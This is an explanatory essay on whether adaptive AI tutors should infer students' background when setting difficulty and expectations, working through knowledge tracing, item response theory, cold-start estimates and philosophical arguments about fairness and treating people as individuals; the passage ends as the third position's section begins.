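# Should adaptive AI tutors infer student background when setting difficulty and expectations?

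## How an adaptive tutor chooses what to set and what to expect

An adaptive tutor is software that changes its tasks, explanations or feedback in response to an estimate of what a student knows. Early tutors ran on rules that specialists wrote by hand. Many newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Adak, Hazra and colleagues note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) that developers can now build a fluent tutor from a single prompt.

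Suppose a girl and a boy, both thirteen, start a unit on linear equations with the same tutor. They do identical work on three opening questions, getting the first two right and dropping a minus sign in the third. The school records available to the tutor show that the girl's family has a low income. The boy has typed that his mother, an engineer, will look over his homework, and from this the tutor guesses that his home is comfortable and well educated. It gives him harder equations and warns him that he will lose marks for dropped signs. It gives her easier equations and a line of praise.

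There are three positions on whether a student's background should affect the difficulty and expectations a tutor sets. Background here means facts about who a student is (race, gender, family income, first language, disability, type of school), as distinct from what the student has shown they can do. The first position is that background is a reasonable first estimate, to be used until the student has answered some questions, because groups of students differ on average in what they have had the chance to learn. The second is that a tutor should judge only the student's work. The third is that background may change the support a student gets (hints, examples, glossaries or extra time), but the tutor should hold everyone to the same standard.

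### Four decisions that look like one

An adaptive tutor sets at least four things that people often treat as one, the student's "level". Task level is how hard the work is. Complexity of explanation covers vocabulary, sentence length and how many steps the tutor leaves unsaid. The standard of feedback is the quality of work the tutor treats as good enough and pushes the student towards. Tone is how warm or blunt the tutor sounds, and how freely it praises.

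A student who arrived from Brazil last year may need short sentences and a definition of the word "coefficient", and still be ready for harder algebra than anyone else in the class. If the tutor treats her English as evidence about her algebra, it sets easier problems when it only needed to change the explanation. A tutor can also hold one student to a lower standard without changing the task or the explanation. For example, it might give two students the same essay question, explained the same way, then tell one that his argument lacks evidence and the other that hers is a great start.

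A tutor can catch a task that is too easy more readily than a standard that is too low. An easy task produces a run of right answers, which the tutor can respond to, but once the tutor has accepted work under a low standard, nothing in the record looks wrong.

### From answers to an estimate

Tutors that predate language models mostly handle the first decision, task level, and they do it with explicit arithmetic. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced the best-known method. Knowledge tracing means updating, after each answer, the estimated probability that a student has learned a skill. The standard version is Bayesian, after the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, set out its four parameters:

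- the probability that the student already knows the skill before the first question;
- the probability of learning it at each practice question;
- the probability of guessing right without knowing it;
- the probability of slipping, that is, answering wrongly despite knowing it.

Call the current estimate *p*, and the last three parameters *t* (learn), *g* (guess) and *s* (slip). After a right answer the tutor computes

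$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g}$$

and after a wrong one

$$p' = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-g)}.$$

It then allows for the chance $t$ that the student learned the skill from the question, which gives a new estimate of $p' + (1-p')t$. Once the estimate passes a threshold, typically 0.95, the tutor counts the skill as mastered and moves on.

This example uses a learning probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a slip probability of 0.1. If a student's estimated probability of knowing the skill starts at 0.5, one right answer raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.818, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.836. The table continues the calculation and compares this student with one who starts at 0.3.

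| | Starts at 0.5 | Starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| After one right answer | 0.836 | 0.693 |
| After two | 0.963 (passes) | 0.919 |
| After three | – | 0.983 (passes) |

The answers and three of the four parameters are the same. Only the starting estimate, or prior, differs, and this is where background can enter. If a developer set it at 0.5 for pupils from one kind of school and 0.3 for pupils from another, the second group would have to answer one more question correctly to demonstrate each skill. In a course of two hundred skills, a strong student in that group might have to answer two hundred extra questions.

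Setting the starting estimate too high also causes mistakes. Suppose that only 30% of the second group know the skill at the outset, but the tutor starts them at 0.5. It will pass them after two right answers, when it estimates that fewer than 4 in 100 still lack the skill. The true figure is about 8 in 100. So the first two positions disagree partly about which mistake is worse, and partly about how long the starting estimate matters. For the two students with the dropped minus sign, starting values of 0.5 and 0.3 would have become 0.79 and 0.63 after the three answers, narrowing the gap from 0.20 to 0.16. The starting estimate can stop mattering sooner with a different run of answers. If both students had missed the first question and got the next three right, both would have passed on the fourth.

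Developers can leave background out of the calculation. *Module 1*, an online case study of knowledge tracing, does this with data from 5,856 students who used the mathematics program MATHia in 12 middle and high schools. But using one set of parameters for everybody can still be unfair. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated slow learners, who had a 0.05 chance of learning the skill at each question, and fast learners, who had a 0.3 chance. They fitted a single model to a mixture of the two, which estimated a learning probability of about 0.1. When the tutor using that model marked the skill as mastered, 5.5% of slow learners had not learned it, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. With the correct model for each group, the figures were 3.0% and 2.0%.

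Doroudi and Brunskill suggest treating learning speed as a proxy for disadvantage, since students from poorer homes may have had less good teaching. That link is an assumption of the simulation, and the two learning speeds it uses are far apart. A developer can also address the problem without using background, either by fitting the parameters to each student's own errors, as Corbett and Anderson tried, or by raising the threshold and accepting that many students will do more practice than they need.

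### Aiming at a success rate

Knowledge tracing settles when to move on. To decide how hard the next question should be, many systems use item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the student's ability θ minus the question's difficulty δ:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

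This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 75% when ability is 1.1 units higher.

*Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes how difficulty is set in Prowise Learn, a Dutch practice platform that about 40,000 children used each week at the start of 2024. Adaptive tests work best with questions that a student has a 50% chance of getting right, because those answers reveal most about ability. Practice systems usually aim for 75% or higher, since their designers think that failing half the time would put children off. The target therefore depends on a judgement about motivation, and Prowise Learn leaves some of that judgement to the child, who can choose an easy, moderate or difficult setting with success rates of 90%, 75% and 60%.

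Calibrated challenge is work on which a student's actual success rate matches the rate the tutor is aiming at. The tutor needs an accurate estimate of her ability to set such work. If it aims at 75% but underestimates her ability by one unit, she will get 89% right, and if it overestimates her ability by one unit, she will get 52% right.

The system corrects itself as answers arrive. It borrows the Elo method from chess ratings: after each answer it moves the ability estimate by a step in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one. In the basic version, with a 75% target, a right answer earns a quarter of a full step and a wrong answer costs three quarters. Work this through for the two mistaken estimates and a lopsidedness appears. The underestimated student climbs by about 0.14 of a step per question on average, while the overestimated student falls by about 0.23.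 A guess that is too low outlasts one that is equally too high. (Prowise Learn also scores the speed of answers, so its own figures will differ.)

The method cannot estimate a new student's ability from answers because there are none yet. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it is an argument for using the student's background. Vermeiren and colleagues acknowledge that the first rating generally does not represent a learner's ability. They adjust the rating in larger steps during the first 20 answers, which requires no information about the child's family.

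### What a language model has instead of an estimate

A language-model tutor keeps no number of this kind unless a developer builds one. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested how well such models adapt without it. They took 75 moments from sessions with Lynnette, an older tutor for equation solving, and asked three models from 2024 what to say next to the student. Then they removed one piece of information at a time: the student's correct steps, the wrong steps, the suggested next step, the skill involved, or the hints. If a model uses a piece of information, its advice should change when that piece is removed. They detected no such change in fourteen of fifteen comparisons; the exception was Llama3-70B, which did respond to the student's errors. These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about the tutors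 of late 2026, but the test showed that putting facts about a student into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will adapt to them.

Developers can add an explicit estimate of the student's ability. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to act as an experienced mathematics teacher, read a question and the conversation about it, and classify the student's current ability as GOOD or BAD. The model receives no information about the student's family beyond what the conversation reveals. Most research systems make no explicit estimate. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 modelled the learner's state explicitly, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next.

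In other tutors, the tutor's picture of the student is spread across the prompt, the memory and the conversation. ChatGPT's study mode has all three. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the mode launched using custom system instructions, which are standing text that the model receives along with the student's messages. OpenAI says the level depends on questions that assess skill and on memory from previous chats. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* says that memory may include learning goals, a preferred style of explanation or topics already studied.

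A starting estimate is harder to find in a language model than in a knowledge tracer, where an engineer can look up the 0.3, check where it came from and change it. A sentence about free school meals could shift a language model's choice of task, explanation, standard and tone together, without changing any stored number that an engineer could inspect.

### Three routes for background

The most obvious way for information about a student's background to reach a tutor is through a profile. A school uploads an enrolment record, a teacher writes a note about the class, or a student mentions being dyslexic. Auditors can test the effect of a profile directly by giving a model the same work with two different descriptions of the student.

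The second route is inference, in which the tutor guesses background from cues such as a name, dialect, spelling or choice of topic. There is evidence that language models make such guesses. The third route is a proxy, a feature that correlates with background closely enough to stand in for it. The usual example is a postcode, but login time could be another. If a tutor had learned from old data to expect less of students who work after ten at night, it would set easier tasks for teenagers with evening jobs without ever estimating their income.

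The routes by which a student's background reaches the tutor need different remedies. A developer can easily delete a profile field, but blocking inference is much harder because the cues are often in the same sentences as the student's answers. The tutor may also need information that acts as a proxy for background, such as spelling in an English lesson. Even someone who wants the tutor to judge only the work has to specify which features of the work count.

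### Who uses these tutors now

Khan Academy, the non-profit behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, reports 1.3 million students on its classroom platform. *One Click Away*, a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, placed Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions and configured it to coach rather than give answers. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that a district in Deer Valley, Arizona, gave 6,000 middle schoolers access to Goblins, a mathematics tutor that speaks Spanish and six other languages. Teachers there chose which problems went to which students, so they made part of the decision about task level.

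The wide use of AI tutors does not prove that they help students learn. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that a large study found Khanmigo did not improve mathematics performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone. Many students also use general chatbots on their own. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* cites a survey in which 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. The foundation plans to trial the guided modes of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in English schools in 2027.

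England's government has gone further and is buying AI tutors specifically to help disadvantaged pupils. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (April 2026) called for tutors for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) that could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year and be available nationally from 2027. Every bidder had to show how its product would benefit disadvantaged pupils, and the tools must adapt to each pupil's needs. The invitation did not specify whether a tutor will have information on which of its pupils are disadvantaged. By June the government had picked six companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

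## The case for using background as a first estimate

A tutor has to choose its first question before the student has answered anything. Any question will suit some level of ability, so the choice amounts to a guess about the student's level, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

*Bayesian Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Matteucci, 2013) explains that an adaptive test, which picks each question based on the answers so far, generally starts every candidate at the population mean. It can also start at a random level or use something already known about the candidate. Supporters of using background can point out that the population mean is itself a group average. A developer who starts a thirteen-year-old at the average for her age has already used a fact about who she is, and few people object. Adding her type of school or her first language would make the group smaller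 and the estimate, on average, more accurate.

Adaptive tutors, like online shops and film sites, face the cold-start problem because they have to make recommendations to new users before they have data on them. Pliakos, Joo and colleagues, in *Integrating Machine Learning into Item Response Theory for Addressing the Cold Start*, cite studies in which new learners found the first recommendations frustrating and gave up on the system. *Alleviating the Cold Start Problem in Adaptive Learning using Data-Driven Difficulty Estimates* compared several ways of predicting how hard facts would be for a learner to memorise. Informed predictions improved accuracy during the session and retention afterwards, provided that the facts varied enough in difficulty. This is good evidence that the first guess matters, but it doesn't show whether the guess should be based on a student's background.

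The cold-start problem also recurs after a tutor has collected data on a student. Van den Noortgate (2019), in *An explanatory item response theory method for alleviating the cold-start problem*, notes that a student may have learned or forgotten a lot during a break. A standard knowledge tracer also keeps a separate estimate for each skill, so it has no data to draw on when a student starts a new skill, even if the student has used it for a year. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, revisit an earlier finding that neural-network models outperform older models partly because they predict better when students are just beginning a skill.

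### Kelley's regression towards the group mean

The statistical argument for using group averages is about a century old. The online essay *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* credits the American psychologist Truman Kelley as one of the first to point out the argument's implications for exams, and lists his books from 1923 and 1927.

Every test score is partly luck. A student with an unusually high score has probably had some good luck, and on a second test she would probably land closer to the average. The best estimate of what she can do therefore lies somewhere between her score and the average of the group she comes from:

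$$\text{estimate} = r \times \text{score} + (1-r) \times \text{group mean}$$

Here *r* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. If the test is perfectly reliable, *r* is 1 and the group mean has no effect on the estimate. Before the student has taken any test, *r* is 0 and the estimate is simply the group mean.

Two students both score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One comes from a group that averages 60, so her estimated true score is 68. The other comes from a group that averages 50, so his is 66. He would have needed to score 72.5 to get the same estimate as her. Kelley's paradox is that the same performance leads to different estimates. Yet if the reliability and the group averages are correct, students from the second group who score 70 will average about 66 on equivalent tests.

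A modern tutor's starting estimate works the same way. The group mean is the prior, and with each answer the tutor gives less weight to the prior and more to the student's own work.

### How much a group average is worth

In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size start using a tutor. On the Rasch scale, ability averages 0 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The groups overlap heavily, and about 31% of the second group are above the first group's average.

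We can measure the tutor's uncertainty as variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the tutor knows only that a student belongs to one group or the other, the variance is 1.0625, of which 1 comes from the spread within groups and 0.0625 from the difference between them. Learning which group she is in removes the 0.0625, or about 6% of the total.

Answers remove more. In the Rasch model, an answer that the student has a probability *P* of getting right carries information $P(1-P)$, which at the usual 75% target is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Information adds to the reciprocal of the variance, so if the tutor already knows the group, the variance left after *n* answers is roughly

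$$\frac{1}{1+0.1875\,n}$$

This is approximate because it assumes that every question has exactly a 75% chance of success. The remaining weight on the group mean shrinks at the same rate. The table follows two students, one from each group, who give the same answers to the same questions.

| Answers so far | Uncertainty within the group removed | Gap between the two students' ratings |
|---|---|---|
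| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 79% | 0.11 |

A single answer reduces uncertainty more than twice as much as the group label does. If the groups' averages were a full unit apart, the label would remove 20% of the uncertainty, slightly more than one answer. So the statistical case for using background is strongest where schooling is most unequal, which is also where people have most reason to worry about using it.

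The same model gives the effect of a wrong first guess. Suppose a student in the second group has an ability of 0, but the tutor assumes she is average for her group. Aiming for a 75% success rate, the tutor will set questions that she gets right 83% of the time. If it makes the opposite mistake and treats a student with an ability of −0.5 as a 0, he will get 65% right.

Ignoring the groups also causes errors. If a tutor starts everyone at the overall mean of −0.25, an average member of the first group will have a success rate of 79%, and an average member of the second 70%. By this estimate, the extra failures caused by ignoring background fall mostly on disadvantaged students. This is the best practical argument for the first position, although a shortfall of five percentage points over a handful of questions is not large.

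### What engineers have counted as background

Real systems can combine many facts, which can improve an estimate by much more than 6%. Pliakos and colleagues tried to predict the ability of 2,044 students who had sat a 20-question university statistics exam, using 23 facts about each student but not that student's answers. Assuming that everyone was average gave a mean squared error of 0.77. Their best method, which averages the predictions of a hundred decision trees, reduced the error by 41%, to 0.45. Four answers give about the same reduction in the invented example.

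Only some of the 23 facts were background in the ordinary sense, though: gender, the language spoken at home, the number of books there, socio-economic status and dyslexia. Others were hours of mathematics a week, progress through school, ambitions in mathematics and how good the students thought they were at it. The 41% is for all 23 facts together. In the second dataset, of 229 students using an online statistics course, the same method cut the error by 28%, and the only personal characteristic was gender. The rest concerned study: campus, year, programme, earlier statistics courses and hours spent in study sessions.

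The technical literature also uses "background" loosely. One early procedure for starting an adaptive test from a "background variable" was illustrated on a Dutch aptitude test, using the time a candidate had taken on a previous test. *Language Proficiency Enhanced Knowledge Tracing* eased the cold-start problem by adding students' language proficiency, which matters because long word problems partly test reading. A proficiency score describes what a student can do, which can't be read off her first language. A Brazilian newcomer whose first language is Portuguese may still score high.

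The cold-start studies support using some prior information, and much of the information they used is about courses taken and skills measured. As supporters of the first position can point out, a tutor often has no such record and may have only a school's enrolment data on the first day. The tutor would then be working with something closer to the 6% than the 41%.

### The charge of colour-blindness

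A moral argument for using background comes mainly from research on predicting which students will drop out, where the practice is common. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, opposes the practice but says that support for it is probably the prevailing view in academic papers.

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) argue in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* that students from some groups face worse conditions, and that a model without data on group membership cannot take those conditions into account. They add that deliberately leaving out such data "can be construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology". Colour-blindness here means the belief that ignoring race is the way to be fair about it, which critics say protects existing inequalities.

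The researchers used data from a large American public university to build dropout models with and without four facts about each student: gender, membership of an under-represented minority, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. Adding these facts hardly changed overall accuracy, but it slightly changed the ranking of students by risk. Among the 14,275 residential students in the test group, first-generation students fell by an average of 62 places in that ranking, and the others rose by 27. One might have expected the opposite, because first-generation students did drop out more often (17.9% against 13.5%).

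Background can raise a model's predictions for disadvantaged students because the same record may mean different things. A good grade earned alongside a part-time job may indicate more potential than the same grade earned with a private tutor, but a model can weigh the two differently only if it has this information. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the general case using college admissions, showing that including race can increase both equity and efficiency. It argues that a preference for fairness should affect the decision that follows a prediction, for example through different admission thresholds for different groups, but not how the prediction is made.

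*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that removing race or sex from a model does not stop it from having discriminatory effects, makes bias harder to detect, and in some cases could make that bias worse. This is a good reason for a developer to keep background data, if only to check how the tutor treats different groups, but it does not show that the tutor should use the data when it picks a question.

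These papers are about prediction, and about who should get help or a college place. None of them proposes easier work for disadvantaged students, and few people defend lowering the level of challenge by group. Predictions have opposite consequences in the two settings. When a dropout model rates a student as high-risk, an adviser may get in touch, and if the model was wrong, the student has lost a few minutes. When a tutor rates a student as weak, she gets easier equations. Separate thresholds also have a different effect in tutoring. A lower threshold for admission gives a student a place, but a lower threshold for mastery moves her on before she has learned the skill.

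The point that records can mean different things also applies only partly to tutoring. An admissions office uses old grades to forecast how someone will do years later under different conditions. A tutor choosing the next equation needs an estimate of what the student can do today, and her answers show that fairly directly. If the tutor were forecasting how fast she would improve with good teaching, her history might well matter, and might be a reason to expect more of her.

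The closest thing to a practical case for giving some groups easier tasks comes from cold-start engineering. A system that has learned to predict ability from socio-economic status will tend to give poorer students easier first questions wherever poorer students scored lower in its data. Developers can build such a system without ever arguing that poorer students should get easier questions.

### The same answers, different ratings

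The two students in the table answer identically. In the Rasch model, if two students have taken the same questions, only the number of right answers counts, and the group mean enters the calculation in the same place as that number. With group averages 0.5 apart and a within-group variance of 1, the difference between the groups is worth exactly half a right answer, whether the students have answered five questions or fifty. Their ratings converge because half an answer matters less as the number of questions grows, but the student from the second group always needs half a right answer more to get the same rating.

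In the example, the ratings that use background are still correct on average for each group. If the tutor ignores the groups, it overrates the second group by an average of 0.25 at the start and about 0.13 after five answers, so its questions will tend to be a little too hard for them. As long as the groups' averages differ, no formula can both be right on average about each group and give equal ratings to equal work, so the developer has to choose. More data will shrink both problems.

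An estimate that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate for many individuals. In the example, starting students at their group's mean instead of the overall mean improves the first guess for 55% of them and worsens it for the other 45%. In the second group, the students with worse guesses are the stronger ones, who have done better than their circumstances would predict, and the tutor underestimates all of them. In the first group, they are the weaker students, whose first questions will be too hard.

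Matteucci, Mignani and Veldkamp (2012), in *The use of predicted values for item parameters in item response theory*, observe that test takers may object that it is unfair to consider anything other than their responses. They avoid this objection by using background information about the questions, such as which arithmetic operations a number puzzle involves, to predict how hard each question will be. A tutor can do the same, which gives it at least an estimate of how hard its questions are when it starts with a new student.

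A milder version of the first position meets much of the objection. The developer uses background to choose the opening question, then estimates ability from the answers alone, so two students who do the same work get the same rating. This gives up some accuracy. Matteucci and Veldkamp (2013), in *On the use of MCMC computerized adaptive testing with empirical prior information*, found that ability estimates became more accurate when background variables went into both the starting point and the later estimates. The milder version also works only if the tutor discards the background information after the opening question. If a knowledge tracer uses background to set a separate starting estimate for each skill, a group difference that fades as students work on one skill returns in full at the start of the next.

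For the girl and the boy with the dropped minus sign, the first position could justify giving the girl an easier opening equation if the tutor knew only family income. With the averages in the example, three identical answers would reduce the gap between the two students from 0.5 to 0.32. Even an accurate estimate of what the girl can do today would not justify warning only the boy about the sign.

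## The case for judging only the student's work

People who want a tutor to judge only the work think the girl has a complaint even if the averages the tutor used to give her easier equations are correct. She did the same work as the boy, and the tutor treated her differently because of what her parents earn.

### Treating students as individuals

The student could complain that the tutor failed to treat her as an individual. Job applicants make similar complaints. In *differences that make a difference*, an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children asks an employer not to judge her by her group. Philosophers disagree about what the duty to treat people as individuals requires, and some doubt that it exists. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, shows why the duty can't simply forbid judging people by group membership. A lost five-year-old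 in a grocery store goes up to someone in uniform, expecting an employee who will help her. She does nothing wrong, even though she is judging a stranger by group membership.

The legal scholar Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues for a narrower duty. He says people are individuals in the morally important sense because they shape their own lives through their choices. Treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and reasonably available. An employer fails to do this if he rejects a man for his criminal record despite obvious evidence that the man has turned his life around. A student who spent the summer practising algebra could similarly object to a tutor that starts her on easier work because of her school.

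But Eidelson's duty does not forbid using group averages. He wrote in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that it does not require anyone "to eschew inductive generalization", and he argues in his later article that respect can even require attention to race. For example, professors respond more often to white men who seek their mentorship, so an admissions committee that treats having a mentor as a sign of intellectual engagement will underrate other applicants unless it corrects for this.

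The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition Beeghly quotes, goes further and thinks we treat someone as an individual only if we use all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. By that definition, a tutor that knew the girl's family income and ignored it could be failing to treat her as an individual, provided that income helps predict what she can do.

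Both definitions do rule out relying on the group alone when better evidence is reasonably available. Beeghly notes that availability depends on how hard the evidence is to get, and an employer may have to decide after one interview. A tutor can give a student 3*x* + 5 = 20 and find out in about a minute whether she can solve it. The moral argument is therefore stronger in tutoring than in most of the cases philosophers discuss, but it supports asking the question without settling what the tutor should assume beforehand.

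### When the averages are right

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu makes the more radical claim that a belief can wrong someone even when statistics support it. She imagines a waiter who expects a black diner to tip less than white diners, cites studies showing that this is true on average, and says he bears no ill will. Basu argues that his belief still wrongs the diner, because we care about what people believe of us as well as how they treat us. If she is right, the accuracy of a tutor's group averages is not enough to make using them acceptable.

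*Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief can wrong someone whether it is true or false, flattering or not. If so, the boy might also have a complaint, since the tutor assumed from his mother's job that he was capable.

Other philosophers deny that a belief can itself wrong someone. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* separates the belief from the things connected with it, which may be objectionable in their own right. Basu asks readers to grant at the outset that the waiter seems to wrong the diner, so her argument has less force for anyone who doesn't share that intuition.

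The case against using students' background in a tutor doesn't depend on a claim this strong, because a tutor acts on its estimate of a student every time it picks a question. Basu's hardest examples are people who never act on what they believe, such as a security guard who suspects a customer of stealing a purse but lets her go.

Basu also describes how a belief affects the way we read later evidence, and we can calculate this effect in knowledge tracing. Suppose two students start with the estimates from the earlier example, 0.5 and 0.3, and give the same three answers, dropping the minus sign in the last. The tutor calculates a 76% chance that the error was a slip by someone who knows the skill if the student started at 0.5, and a 59% chance if the student started at 0.3.

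Defenders of group averages reply that every estimate generalises from other people. Liu and Liang (2020) quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote that what looks like individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". A tutor estimates how hard a question is from other students' answers. When it predicts that a girl who got two questions right will probably get the third, it is treating her like earlier students who got two right.

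This reply refutes the claim that judging the work avoids generalising altogether, but it doesn't make all generalisations equally fair. A student can improve her answers by learning, which will raise the tutor's estimate, but she can't change her parents' income. The distinction is imperfect, since her answers also depend on how well she was taught, which she didn't choose.

### Background as a check on the model

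Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for practical reasons. They generally recommend using background to check whether a model is fair rather than to make its predictions. They write about dropout, so not all of their arguments apply to tutoring.

One argument for judging only the student's work is that background gives an adviser little to act on. A school can address a student's absences, but it generally can't house a homeless family. Adding background can also make a model give less weight to correlated facts that are more useful. In some real systems, a single demographic variable accounted for over a quarter of the predictive power.

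A tutor can always act on background by setting an easier question. But it can't tell from family income whether the girl needs help with negative numbers or with brackets, while it might be able to tell from her dropped minus sign. Baker and colleagues also distinguish background from what they call mediating variables, through which background has its effects. For instance, poverty may cause absences, and absences may cause a student to drop out whether or not she is poor. In tutoring, the useful mediating variable might be a unit on negative numbers that the girl missed. The tutor can test for that gap and teach the unit.

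They also argue that predictions can reinforce existing bias. Wolff and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could predict course grades better by adding a demographic variable. They did not name it in the paper, but when asked at the conference, they said it was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group got lower course grades. Baker and colleagues think the model had learned the instructors' bias. This worry applies less to algebra, where a computer can mark the answers, than to essays, where the data consist of teachers' judgements. Bias can also hurt students from advantaged groups. A model that relies heavily on background may rate a wealthy white student as low-risk while he is failing his classes, so nobody helps him.

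The argument that carries over most directly to tutoring is that demographic categories are crude. In Britain, "Asian" covers people with roots in China, India and Pakistan. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black or African-American speak a language other than English at home. An average for such a category may describe few of its members well, whether a tutor is choosing an equation or a college is predicting dropout.

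Baker and colleagues allow exceptions. They think using background may be less harmful when little is at stake and students make the final choice, as when a tutor ranks mathematics problems that differ only in their cover stories. But they warn that small average differences can grow even then, because students rarely choose what the system ranks low for them.

Their alternative, checking the model separately for each group, is straightforward in tutoring. If a tutor aims for a 75% success rate and students from poorer homes get 88% of their questions right, the tutor is underestimating them.

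### How a low estimate can come true

The arguments so far leave out that a tutor changes a student's ability as well as measuring it. A low estimate can therefore become true because the tutor acted on it.

Economists have studied the same problem in hiring. In *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1992) modelled employers' beliefs and workers' productivity as depending on each other. Workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers see only an imperfect test result and use it to decide who gets a demanding job.

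In a simplified version with invented numbers, 30% of trained workers clearly pass the test and 70% get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 30% get an unclear result and 70% clearly fail. The employer gives the job to anyone who is at least 60% likely to have trained. The cost of training varies between workers, spread evenly from zero to the full value of the job, so if training raises the chance of getting the job by 70 percentage points, 70% of workers will train.

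Suppose the employer believes that 70% of one group have trained. A worker from that group with an unclear result is then 84% likely to have trained, so he gets the job. Training raises a worker's chance of being hired from 30% to 100%, and 70% of the group train. Suppose the employer also believes that only 30% of another group have trained. A worker from that group with an unclear result is then only 50% likely to have trained, so he doesn't get the job. Training raises a worker's chance of being hired only from zero to 30%, and 30% of the group train. The employer is right about both groups, although they started out identical.

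Coate and Loury asked what would happen if a law required the employer to give the job to the same share of each group. In the example, the employer could apply the generous rule to both groups. Training would then improve a worker's chance of the job equally in both, and the stereotype would disappear. Or the employer could meet the requirement by also hiring 57% of the second group's clear failures. An untrained worker in that group would then have a 70% chance of the job, so training would still add only 30 percentage points. As a result, 30% of the group would train, and the employer's low opinion of them would still be correct.

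Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, call the first outcome benign and the second patronising. Their laboratory experiments readily produced the benign outcome, but not the patronising one as the theory predicted. So the model shows that a false belief can become true, but not how often it does. The patronising outcome is more worrying for tutoring, because a tutor that accepts weak work from students it expects little of gives them less reason to improve.

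A tutor can also confirm a low estimate without affecting anyone's motivation, because it chooses the questions that provide its evidence. By the formula given earlier, a question a student has a 95% chance of getting right provides 0.0475 units of information about her ability, about a quarter as much as a question at the usual 75%.

Suppose a tutor estimates that a student is weak and gives her easy questions, but her ability is one unit higher than the estimate. The table shows how many mistakes to expect in 20 questions.

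| Success rate the tutor aims for | Mistakes if its estimate is right | Mistakes if she is one unit better |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

On the easy questions, one careless error could hide the difference. Even if the tutor chooses questions that it expects each student to get right 75% of the time, its estimates improve more slowly for the students it underestimates. Each answer provides about half the usual information if the tutor rates a student one unit too low, and about a third more than usual if it rates her one unit too high.

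Enough answers would still reveal the tutor's mistake, but by then the student would have spent time practising things she already knew. If the tutor held back equations with *x* on both sides until the spring, she might be unable to solve them in June, and a test would then confirm the low estimate. Experiments are needed to establish whether low expectations have this effect in real classrooms.

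### The default student

The main objection to leaving out background is that the tutor then defaults to an average student, which, as the earlier examples showed, suits some groups better than others. This default can also affect how the tutor reads the work. A student from Brazil may write two and a half as "2,5", because Brazilians use a decimal comma. A tutor built around American students might mark that as an arithmetic mistake.

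Defenders can reply that the tutor should accept both notations from everyone, which doesn't require knowing where anyone is from. To find each student's starting point, they would give everyone the same kind of short diagnostic, perhaps five questions that begin at medium difficulty and get harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The tutor would then update its estimate in large steps at first, as Prowise Learn does.

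Diagnostic questions can be harder than practice questions because their purpose is to measure. In the earlier example, knowing a student's group removed about 6% of the tutor's uncertainty. Asking her one question that she had an even chance of getting right would remove about 21%, and asking five such questions would remove about 57%.

This approach has drawbacks. Students would get about half the diagnostic questions wrong, which may discourage some of them, and the tutor would need to repeat the diagnostic after a long break or at the start of an unfamiliar topic. A nervous student might do badly, although fast updating would let her recover quickly. Students from the lower-scoring group would still get questions that were slightly too hard for a while. Defenders accept these drawbacks because they think a few extra wrong answers do less harm than weeks of work that is too easy.

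A diagnostic works less well when a student can't show what she knows. The student from Brazil might miss four out of five word problems in English and get all five right in Portuguese.

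## The case for adapting support while holding the standard

People who hold the third position would let a tutor use the fact that the student from Brazil reads Portuguese to translate her word problems or define hard words, but not to choose easier equations or accept a worse answer.

### Same goal, different route

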